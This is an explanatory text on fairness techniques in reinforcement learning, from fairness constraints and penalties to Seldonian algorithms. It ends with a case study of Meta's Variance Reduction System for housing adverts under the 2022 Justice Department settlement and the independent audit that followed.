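Preprocessing removes every difference that the model attributes to the group, including real differences in need. If group 2's patients really had less pain, the method would still treat their 4s like group 1's 6s. It also spreads errors in the reward across the groups instead of correcting them. If two groups of the same size benefit equally from a live call, but group 1 reports a benefit of 1.0 and group 2 only 0.2, the new reward is 0.6 for everyone.

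### Limiting the gap between groups

Other methods leave the records alone and restrict the policies the agent may choose. Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, set the problem out like this:

maximise J(π) subject to |J_A(π) − J_B(π)| ≤ ε

J(π) is the policy's expected return, J_A and J_B are the returns for the two groups, and ε is the largest gap allowed. The returns need not use the same reward. In one of their examples J is a bank's profit, while J_A and J_B count the loans each group receives. (Counting loans treats one that ends in default as a benefit, so the delayed harm described earlier could still occur.)

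Deep learning methods often turn the limit into a penalty, using an expression called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(|J_A(π) − J_B(π)| − ε), with λ ≥ 0

The agent looks for the policy that maximises L, while the training procedure raises λ whenever the gap exceeds ε and lowers it when the gap is smaller.

Suppose two groups of 100 patients share 100 live calls, and a call lowers a patient's risk score by 4 points in group A and 3 in group B. Without a limit on the gap between the groups' average reductions, the best policy gives group A every call. The average reduction is then 4 points in group A, zero in group B and 2 overall. If the gap can be at most ε = 0.5, the best policy gives each group 50 calls, for average reductions of 2.0 points in group A, 1.5 in group B and 1.75 overall. The limit therefore reduces the total benefit by an eighth.

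Training with a fixed penalty would not reliably produce this policy. If λ is below 1/14, the agent still gives group A every call. If λ is above 1/14, it gives group A 43 calls and group B 57, which closes the gap completely but reduces reward more than the limit requires. This is a reason to keep adjusting λ during training, although the policy may then swing between the two extremes.

A limit on total returns also does not control when each group benefits. A programme could meet it by giving group A all the calls for six weeks and group B all the calls for the next six. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* prevents this by requiring demographic parity or equal opportunity at every step. Its algorithm allows small violations at first and tightens the limit as data accumulate. It works only for problems with a small number of states, and it assumes that some policy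 can meet the fairness requirements.

A limit also doesn't determine which group has to change. Satija and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of agent that cross a grid to reach a star. One kind moves reliably, and the other is often knocked off course. The fair policy sends the reliable agents on a longer route, so that both kinds take about the same time. This is levelling down, because the less reliable agents were already doing as well as they could. Satija and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say it would be better to improve the results of the group that is behind.

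### A fairness penalty in a berry-picking game

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps to keep learning stable. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, add a penalty to it, which is λ multiplied by:

α × (gap in rewards so far) + β × (gap in predicted future rewards)

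The first term responds to past inequality, and the second uses the agents' value estimates to discourage future inequality.

They tested the method in a game where agents plant, ripen and eat red or blue berries. Half of the agents can move only every second turn, which represents a disability. Each policy trained for 1,000 games and then played 1,000 new ones. The best settings cut the gap in reward between fast and slow agents by 50% to 60%.

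In the four settings that did best on demographic parity, fast agents lost 45% to 56% of their reward and slow agents lost 44% to 53%. La Malfa and colleagues find it encouraging that both groups lost similar amounts. But they define the gap as a difference in reward, so halving everyone's reward would halve the gap without giving slow agents a larger share. Much of the measured improvement may come from this overall drop in reward. When the penalty compared agents who preferred the same colour of berry, the fairer policies relied on moving around and obstructing other players.

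Some settings of a version based on counterfactual fairness sacrificed less reward. One raised the reward of fast agents by 5% and of slow agents by 18%, but it left more unfairness than the strictest setting.

Larger penalties did not reliably produce fairer policies. The demographic parity gap was smallest with α at 0 and β at 0.25, and no clear pattern linked the settings to the results. A developer would have to try many combinations, which is easy in a game but hard with patients. The game also doesn't test biased records, because the slow agents really are slower.

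### Learning from possibly discriminatory decisions

Frauen and colleagues designed FairPol for records of past decisions that may have been discriminatory. It first trains three neural networks together. One turns each person's non-sensitive traits into a new set of numbers, the second uses those numbers to predict the outcome, and the third uses them to predict the sensitive attribute. Training adjusts the first network until its numbers help predict the outcome but not the sensitive attribute. A policy that uses only these numbers should treat the groups alike.

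The second stage chooses such a policy. It can simply maximise the average outcome, or it can include a penalty for the gap between the groups' outcomes:

V(π) − λ|V₁(π) − V₂(π)|

A third option is to maximise whichever of V₁ and V₂ is smaller. The table shows the results on 3,000 simulated loan applicants. Higher values are better.

| Policy | Everyone | Worse-off group | Better-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
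| No fairness rule | 1.24 | 0.74 | 1.46 |
| Equal actions | 1.01 | 0.02 | 1.43 |
| Equal actions, with a penalty on the gap | 0.86 | 0.34 | 1.09 |
| Equal actions, best result for the worse-off group | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Requiring equal actions left the worse-off group with almost nothing, as this group needed different decisions from the other group. More data would not have helped, because a policy based on perfect knowledge of the simulation did no better for that group under the same rule.

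The last row shows why a comparison needs a baseline. Compared with the policy with no fairness rule, the policy in that row is levelling down, since the better-off group loses half its benefit and the worse-off group gains nothing. But it moves a large benefit to the group that had almost none under the policy with equal actions alone.

Frauen and colleagues also used data from Oregon, which in 2008 offered free health insurance to about 30,000 people on low incomes. The policy had to decide whom to insure to lower the cost of medical care. Requiring equal actions cut the correlation between a person's sex and the recommendation from 0.129 to 0.015, but lowered the estimated value by about 5%. The penalty on the gap did not change the values for men or women. Maximising the worse result gave men a value of 0.100, compared with 0.101 without a fairness rule.

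Oregon chose people by lottery, so this experiment could not show whether FairPol corrects discriminatory decisions. The method also assumes that there are no hidden confounders and that every kind of person had some chance of each decision.

### Fair actions and fair outcomes together

Bian and colleagues try to equalise both actions and outcomes among people with the same recorded traits. They prove when this is possible. Let d₁ be how much better group A does than group B after a live call, and d₀ the same difference after a recording. If everyone gets a live call with probability p, the groups' average outcomes are equal when:

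p × d₁ + (1 − p) × d₀ = 0

Suppose group A does 1 point better after a live call and 3 points worse after a recording. Then making a live call with probability p = 0.75 balances the two differences, because 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3. But if group A does better after both, no probability can balance them, so no policy is fair in both senses.

In that case the method looks for policies where neither gap can shrink unless the other grows, and picks the one with the highest value. It finds these policies by weighting the two gaps and minimising the larger result, then repeating this with many different weights. Minimising the sum of the weighted gaps instead would miss some good compromises. In one of Bian and colleagues' examples, the action and outcome gaps are 0 and 0.70 for the first policy, 0.40 and 0.66 for the second, and 1 and 0.50 for the third, and minimising the sum would not select the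 second policy under any weights.

They tested the method on 18,276 Belgian motor insurance customers, whom a policy labelled as low or high risk, and on 335 applicants to a training programme for entrepreneurs. In both tests, the sensitive attribute was sex.

| Data | Policy | Value | Action gap | Outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | No fairness rule | −9.38 | 0.33 | 1.14 |
| Insurance | Both gaps reduced | −10.16 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
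| Training | No fairness rule | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Training | Both gaps reduced | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The gaps are averages of squared differences, which makes small differences look smaller. An action gap of 0.33 corresponds to a typical difference of 57 percentage points between men and women with the same traits, and a gap of 0.03 corresponds to a difference of 17 points.

Bian and colleagues call the method's loss of revenue modest. In the insurance data it was 0.78, which is not especially small, since the largest loss among the fair policies they compared was 0.96. They also simulated premiums, which the data lacked, and adjusted them partly by sex, so some of the outcome gap came from how they constructed the premiums.

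Without a limit on places, the best policy in the training data was to admit everyone, so the actions were equal without any correction. The conflict appeared only when Bian and colleagues capped admissions at 179. Both tests concern single decisions, so they do not show whether the method works for an agent that acts repeatedly.

### Methods that can refuse to return a policy

All of these methods return a policy even if there are too few records to show whether it is fair. In 2019, Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed a stricter design, called Seldonian algorithms. The algorithm uses one part of the records to find a promising policy and the other part to calculate a high-confidence upper limit on how unfair that policy might be. If the limit is acceptable, it returns the policy. Otherwise, it reports "no solution found". The two parts must be separate because a policy tends to look fairer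 on the data used to select it.

Suppose a programme accepts a policy only with 95% confidence that group B's success rate is at most 10 percentage points below group A's. The test data contain the equivalent of 400 people from group A and 25 from group B, about half of whom succeed, and the estimated gap is 4 points. The margin of error is 17 points, so the true gap could be as large as 21 points, and the algorithm returns no policy. With the same estimated gap, the algorithm would need about 355 people from group B to approve the policy.

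The guarantee limits the chance of approving an unfair policy. It doesn't ensure that the algorithm will find a fair one, since an algorithm that never approved any policy would also satisfy it. When the algorithm approves no policy, the existing practice continues, and that practice may be the same discrimination that produced the records. The test also relies on the recorded outcome and on the assumption that future patients will resemble past ones.

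An agent that learns online has to make a decision about each person, even while it is still learning. Satija and colleagues therefore give it a policy already known to be fair, to use until it has learned enough. For a lender, that could be to approve everyone, which treats the groups equally but is expensive. Before the agent tries a new policy, it calculates the largest plausible gap between two groups by subtracting the lowest plausible return for one from the highest plausible return for the other. If the estimates are 0.60 ± 0.05 and 0.55 ± 0.10, the gap could be as large as 0.20, and a limit of 0.10 would rule the policy out for now.

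They prove that in small problems, with high probability, the agent never breaks the limit while it learns. In a lending simulation, it almost never did, while an agent that treated its estimates as correct broke the limit many times. The guarantee is weaker with neural networks. One of their two deep learning versions has only an approximate bound on the worst violation, and the other, based on the Lagrangian, has none. They tested both versions on simulated robots with different feet, friction or body size.

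### Safety thresholds for each group

The Medicaid care company Waymark has published a method that sets a separate safety threshold for each group. In *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025) first train a model to predict an adverse event, such as an emergency visit, from a patient's situation. They then set the thresholds either to classify the same share of situations as safe in every group (here about 90%) or to classify as many as possible as safe while keeping each group's rate of harm below a cap. Groups with fewer than 200 records share one threshold because their own would be unreliable.

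The last step trains a policy to copy the recorded actions in the safe situations. This is behaviour cloning on selected records, so the policy keeps any discrimination in those actions. Basu and colleagues say that the method "cannot repair upstream data bias".

The first way equalised the shares, with 87.5% to 88.1% of situations counted as safe in each racial group. But the estimated value of the policy was indistinguishable from that of ordinary behaviour cloning, and the differences in outcomes remained. Hispanic patients scored −0.199 and White patients −0.127, the same as under a simpler method that reweighted the records.

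The second way had almost no effect. The cap on the rate of harm was about 3.1%, 2 percentage points above the rate under a single threshold. Across nearly all situations combined, the rate was already below the cap, at 1.6% to 1.8%, so the method counted over 99% of situations as safe.

In *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied an earlier version, with one threshold for everyone, to 2.77 million decisions about 168,126 patients. Harm followed 1.82% of all decisions and 1.15% of those in situations classed as safe. They describe this as a 37% reduction, but no harm was prevented, because removing the situations with the highest predicted risk lowers the average of the rest whatever the policy does. The patients in the removed situations may also be the ones who most need good decisions.

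The study of group thresholds also shows that results can be hard to reproduce. For comparison, it reports the value of a policy trained with CQL, a pessimistic algorithm that doesn't use the thresholds. The estimates should have been similar each time, but they ranged from −4.3 to 4.2. The reward was never above zero, so none of the positive values can be right. A developer who ran the comparison only once could have concluded that either method was better.

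### Which remedy fits which fault?

| Remedy | What it can repair | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| New records | Too few examples of an action, or outcomes missing for some people | A bad reward, misreported states |
| Reweighting | Groups whose share of the records differs from their share of the population | Too few people, wrong labels |
| New reward label | A proxy such as cost | Actions nobody tried, misreported states |
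| Sequential preprocessing | Group differences in the state | A bad reward, hidden confounders |
| Limit or penalty on the gap | Unequal results, as the reward measures them | Errors in the reward, levelling down |
| Fair off-policy learning | Group information in the state, unequal measured results | Hidden confounders, actions nobody tried |
| Refusal without enough evidence | Approval of a policy on thin data | Unfairness in existing practice |
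| Safety thresholds by group | Unequal shares of situations counted as safe | Discrimination in the recorded actions |

A developer should usually check the reward first, because most of the other remedies depend on it. If the reward is money saved, limiting the gap in reward between groups equalises savings but doesn't help patients who are sicker than their spending suggests. A high-confidence test would then confirm only that the savings are equal.

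The remedies can also work against each other. Equal actions can widen a gap in outcomes, as they did in Frauen and colleagues' simulation. Setting aside test data for a guarantee leaves fewer records for learning about a small group.

### Is it fair to use the sensitive attribute?

Several of these methods treat people differently because of their group. Sequential preprocessing requires each patient's group for every decision. With separate thresholds, a 5% risk can count as safe for one patient and unsafe for another. A group 1 patient who reports a 4 and gets a recording could object that a group 2 patient with the same report gets a counsellor. In hiring, where the same objection arises, American law has barred employers since 1991 from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, by race or sex.

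But the two patients are not in the same position if group 2 under-reports its pain. One feels a 4 and the other a 6, and a policy that ignores the group gives less help to the person in more pain. Frauen and colleagues' simulation shows how much a ban can harm the worse-off group, which lost almost all its benefit when the policy could neither use the attribute nor infer it.

This reply is convincing only when there is evidence that the records are wrong. If group 2's reports are accurate, the correction takes calls away from people in greater pain. Even if the group under-reports on average, some of its members don't, and the correction overstates their pain.

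Using the attribute in training but not in decisions, as FairPol does, addresses the complaint about unequal treatment, but it is also what did so much harm in the simulation. A better measure of pain would avoid more of this conflict. If the programme also asked patients what they could no longer do because of their pain, and the groups answered equally accurately, there would be less reason for the policy to use the group at all.

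## What happened when Meta used reinforcement learning to reduce discrimination in advertising?

In January 2023 Meta began using a reinforcement learning system, the Variance Reduction System (VRS), to influence who sees housing adverts on its apps in the United States. The system narrowed the gaps that Meta had agreed to narrow, but an independent test found that adverts reached fewer people for the same money.

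### Uneven delivery and the 2022 settlement

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, and Meta's algorithms then choose who in that audience sees the advert. Whenever a space comes up on someone's screen, adverts compete for it in an auction. The one with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is a prediction, learned from past behaviour, of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose an advertiser bids $10 per click on a housing advert, and the model predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click. (The numbers in this and later examples are invented.) Ignoring quality, the advert is worth $0.30 when the user is a man and $0.20 when the user is a woman. If a rival advert is worth $0.25 for everyone, every man sees the housing advert and no woman does. A small difference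 in the data can therefore cause a large difference in who sees housing adverts.

In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues ran adverts on Facebook with neutral targeting and found that the platform delivered housing and job adverts unevenly by race and sex. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that later tests of job adverts, and of the college adverts described earlier, found differences in delivery that may break anti-discrimination law.

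The Justice Department sued Meta on June 21, 2022. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse describes the suit as the first federal case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The department objected to Meta's ad delivery algorithms and to two targeting practices. One let advertisers include or exclude people by protected traits, and the other found users who resembled an advertiser's existing audience.

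The two sides had already agreed to settle, so no court decided whether Meta's delivery of housing adverts was illegal. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, stopped offering its audience-matching tool for housing adverts, and agreed to build the VRS.

### How Meta measures the gap

The settlement compares two sets of shares. The eligible share is the part of the target audience that belongs to a group, and the delivered share is the part of the advert's impressions that the group receives. (An impression is one showing of an advert to one user.) Meta calls the difference between them "variance", which here does not have its usual statistical meaning:

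variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

The sum covers every group. If the audience is 50% men and 50% women, but men get 40% of the impressions and women get 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 10%. This is the share of impressions that would have to move from women to men to match the audience. Race has four categories (Black, Hispanic, White and other), and Meta estimates each user's race from their surname and zip code.

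Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* that whether zero variance counts as equal opportunity or demographic parity depends on what targeting means. It resembles equal opportunity if everyone in the target audience counts as qualified to see the advert, but is closer to demographic parity if targeting is only a rough guess at who might be interested.

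The eligible share, however, weights each user by the number of adverts they saw on Meta's apps in the previous 30 days. If 100 men saw 100 adverts each and 100 women saw 300 each, the eligible shares would be 25% for men and 75% for women. This is a sensible baseline for an advertising system, because people who spend longer online have more chances to see any advert, but matching it does not give every person an equal chance to see an advert for a home.

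### The state, the actions and the reward

For each user and housing advert, the state consists of a list of numbers summarising the user's past activity and the sign of the advert's latest measured gap, which shows, for example, whether women have so far received too few or too many of the impressions. The agent does not receive the size of the gap, so it responds the same way to a gap of 1 point as to a gap of 20.

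The agent can either multiply the advert's bid by a fixed factor or leave it unchanged. The factor is large enough to put the advert at the top of the auction about 40% of the time. In the example above, multiplying the bid by 1.3 would make the housing advert worth $0.26 when the user is a woman, enough to beat its rival. In a stronger version, the system lowers the bid whenever the agent does not raise it.

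The reward arrives late. To protect users' privacy, Meta measures an advert's audience only after a batch of k impressions, and adds random noise to the counts. It has not published k. At the end of a batch, the reward is:

R = impressions shown to under-served groups − impressions shown to over-served groups + noise

If women are under-served and a batch of five impressions reaches three women and two men, the reward is 1 before noise. The agent gets only this total and has to work out which of the five choices helped.

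Meta trained the agent on records of real auctions, which a simulator re-ran with random changes to the bids. This gave the training data higher bids for many kinds of user, which the real records might have lacked. A neural network then gave each raised bid a score, and training adjusted the scores so that their sum in each batch was as close as possible to the batch's reward. Timmaraju and colleagues also copied every batch with the gap reversed, so that each group was under-served as often as it was over-served. Once deployed, the agent raises a bid if its score is positive, and its policy stays fixed.

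Suppose 70% of users with a certain pattern of activity are women. When women are under-served, showing the advert to such a user has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the agent raises the bid. When women are over-served, the expected reward is −0.4, so the agent does not raise it. The network never receives anyone's sex, but it has to learn a close proxy for it. The VRS therefore depends on the same correlations that make hiding a sensitive attribute ineffective elsewhere. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) acknowledges that the user summaries probably correlate with demographic traits, but stresses that many unrelated things also affect them.

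The VRS is a simple form of reinforcement learning. Timmaraju and colleagues treat the agent's choices as having no effect on later states, so the agent does not need to plan ahead, much as in a contextual bandit. That is accurate within a batch, but the impressions in one batch affect the gap that Meta measures next. Ignoring this effect probably does little harm, since the agent can reverse course after the next measurement.

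The system uses separate agents for sex and race, and raises a bid only if both agents output an increase. Suppose Black users and women are both under-served. For a Black man, the race agent would output an increase but the sex agent would not, so the bid would stay the same. In the stronger version, the system would lower the bid, even though Black users are under-served.

The system also corrects gaps without fixing their causes. It responds the same way whether a gap comes from biased predictions, competition between advertisers or chance, so the models that predict clicks can keep any bias they have learned.

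### Meta's own results

Timmaraju and colleagues tested both versions in the simulator and then for two weeks on Meta's real advertising system. The table shows how much each version reduced the share of housing adverts with a gap above 10%, counting only adverts with at least 300 impressions.

| Version | Sex, simulation | Sex, live test | Race, simulation | Race, live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
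| Raises bids only | 84% | 54% | 51% | 30% |
| Raises and lowers bids | 92% | 76% | 68% | 54% |

These are relative reductions, so if 40% of adverts had exceeded the limit beforehand, the stronger version's live results would leave about 9% above it for sex and 18% for race. The live comparison used randomly allocated groups, so it is good evidence that the system worked on Meta's measure.

Every result was worse on live traffic than in simulation. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute this to the extra components needed to run the system on real traffic and to a simulator that did not perfectly imitate the auctions. Other methods that have succeeded only in simulation may also lose some of their benefit when deployed.

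Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) also lists limits of the VRS, including measurement delays and adverts with few impressions. The VRS makes no adjustments during the first batch. Suppose a batch is 100 impressions, the eligible audience is half men and half women, and the first batch goes to 70 men and 30 women. If all later impressions are split evenly, men's share of impressions ends 6.7 percentage points above their share of the eligible audience for an advert with 300 impressions, and 2 points above it for one with 1,000.

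### The targets and the official checks

The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the court in January 2023 that it had agreed targets with Meta. The table gives the share of housing adverts with more than 1,000 impressions that had to stay within each limit.

| Largest gap allowed | By April 30, 2023 | By August 31, 2023 | By December 31, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
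| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
| Race, 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| Race, 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% |

The final targets were slightly lower when adverts with as few as 300 impressions were included, at 90.2% for sex and 80.1% for race with a 10% limit.

An outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, had to check Meta's figures every four months. Guidehouse confirmed that Meta met the targets for September to December 2023, when the final targets were due, and again for May to August 2024.

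Imana and colleagues explain that the reviewer made these checks by recalculating the gaps from totals that Meta supplied. It ran no adverts of its own and received no information on costs, so it could catch an error in Meta's arithmetic more easily than one in Meta's data. Meta paid for the review, but the Justice Department had to approve the reviewer.

### The independent test

Imana and colleagues ran each of six adverts twice, once with the VRS and once without. They could not run real housing adverts without the VRS, because advertisers must declare such adverts as housing and Meta may reject undeclared ones. Instead, they used other adverts and switched the VRS on by declaring them as housing. One advert was for a hair product associated with Black women, one for golf, two for universities, one for insurance and one for a financial product.

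For each advert, the researchers measured the gap by race and by sex, and repeated each measurement on three audiences, which made 36 pairs. Each audience came from North Carolina voter records and listed 7,500 each of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each advert ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and got about 1,500 impressions on average.

The racial gap was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system. With it, the gap was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The gap by sex needed less correction because it was already under 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs.

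Imana and colleagues did not have Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the delivered shares of all the adverts that used the VRS. The averages were 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% men and 55% women. Defining the target from the VRS's own results makes the VRS look accurate almost automatically. But separate evidence supports the estimates, because the audiences were about 43% Black and 45% male after Meta matched more of the white voters and women on the lists to real accounts.

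In October 2023 Meta extended the VRS to job and credit adverts, which the settlement did not require, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). Imana and colleagues tested this by also running the hair advert under the job and credit labels. The gaps in the table use their estimate that 42% of the eligible audience was Black.

| How the hair advert was declared | Black share of impressions | Racial gap |
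|---|---|---|
| Not declared | 60–65% | 18–23% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% | 13–18% |
| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2% |

The system did far less under the labels with no legal targets. This test used only one advert and three audiences, but the difference was large and appeared in all three. The result suggests that the settlement's targets, not just the technology, produced the improvement in housing.

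### Fewer people for the same money

Adverts with the VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached was 12.02% higher. A $20 advert that would have reached 1,000 people without the VRS would reach about 902 with it. Imana and colleagues argue that the system makes impressions scarcer and therefore more expensive.

The average cost rose in this test. Meta had said in *Toward fairness in personalized ads* that changing the pacing multiplier, the part of the bid that the VRS adjusts, does not necessarily change what an advertiser pays. That may be true of a single auction, because the final price also depends on the other adverts in it.

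The test may not fully isolate the effect of the VRS. Meta also says that it removes sensitive information from the models that deliver housing, job and credit adverts, so a "housing" label could change delivery in other ways. The weak effect of the job and credit labels suggests that removing this information explains little of the fall in the racial gap. It could still explain some of the extra cost, because models with less information may predict less accurately who will click. The two versions of each advert also ran on separate audiences, to stop them from competing with each other, so they may have competed against different adverts.

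Imana and colleagues then looked for levelling down in the six pairs that used the hair advert. In four of them, both groups saw less of the advert when the VRS was on. In a fifth, one group lost a lot of exposure without a matching gain for the other. Six pairs are too few to show how often this happens, and missing an advert for a hair product is less harmful than missing one for housing. But the test shows that the system can meet its target without helping either group.

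### What the settlement's measure allows

The settlement does not prevent that result. Suppose an advert has equal eligible shares but reaches 600 men and 400 women once each, a gap of 10%. Meta could close the gap by showing the advert to 500 of each. It could also show the advert to 400 of each, which would take it away from 200 men without helping any woman. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that the VRS not reduce an advert's total impressions, which would rule out the second solution.

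Another problem is that counting impressions instead of people can hide a disparity. If an advert appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women have received equal shares of the impressions. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see the advert.

The targets also count every advert equally, whatever its size. The final target for race let 19% of adverts exceed the 10% limit. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political adverts with 1.3 billion impressions, Imana and colleagues found that the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of impressions. There is no evidence that Meta exempted its largest adverts, and housing adverts may vary less in size, but the reviewer could have checked. Imana and colleagues recommend separate targets for small and large campaigns.

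Measuring race and sex separately can hide a gap between groups defined by both. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, points out that the VRS does not protect people from discrimination based on a combination of traits. If the audience has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, Meta could give half of the impressions to Black women and half to white men. The gaps by race and by sex would both be zero, even though no Black man or white woman had seen the advert.

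### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tested a much simpler method. They split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared their combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used the VRS. Across 36 comparisons, the split campaigns nearly always reached more people in every group, and at a lower cost per person.

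This is good evidence that the VRS is not the cheapest way to reach all of these groups. It doesn't show that fairness adds no cost, because the comparison was with the VRS, not with an ordinary campaign, which also reached more people than the VRS.

Giving each group an equal budget doesn't guarantee equal delivery either, as Imana and colleagues acknowledge. If $10 buys 1,000 impressions among men but 500 among women, men get two thirds of the total. If men and women each make up half the eligible audience, that is a gap of about 17 percentage points. Meta could correct this by moving money between groups, but small groups would still be a problem. Dividing the audience by two sexes and the settlement's four racial categories already requires eight campaigns, each with an eighth of the budget if the split is equal.

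Meta does not let housing advertisers target by sex or race, so Meta would have to split their budgets this way for them, using its own estimates of race. Openly using race to allocate money raises the same objection as setting separate thresholds for each group. The VRS avoids using an individual's recorded race or sex, but it still has to favour users whose activity resembles that of the under-served group. Splitting the budget would at least let advertisers see how much of their money Meta spends on each group.

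### Does the settlement still bind Meta?

Meta published its defence of the VRS in 2023, before the independent test, so the defence does not cover the higher cost or the weaker results for job and credit adverts. Austin, then Meta's vice president of civil rights, said the system makes advert delivery more equitable and pointed to the reviewer's reports. This claim is correct by the settlement's measure, and the independent test supports it. The dispute is over whether closing a gap in impressions is enough if fewer people see the adverts.

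The U.S. Department of Justice told the court that the settlement would end on June 27, 2026. Unless the court extended it, Meta no longer has to meet the targets or pay for outside reviews, and the government is no longer bound by its promise not to sue again over the same allegations. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta, but federal agencies now give disparate impact cases low priority.

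It is not publicly known whether Meta still runs the VRS. The end of the settlement did not require Meta to switch it off, and Meta had already chosen to use it for job and credit adverts. But Meta now has less reason to keep a system that makes adverts cost more. It could also keep the system but loosen its limits. Outsiders could find out by repeating the independent test, which used 36 pairs of adverts with a budget of $20 per advert, or $1,440 in total.
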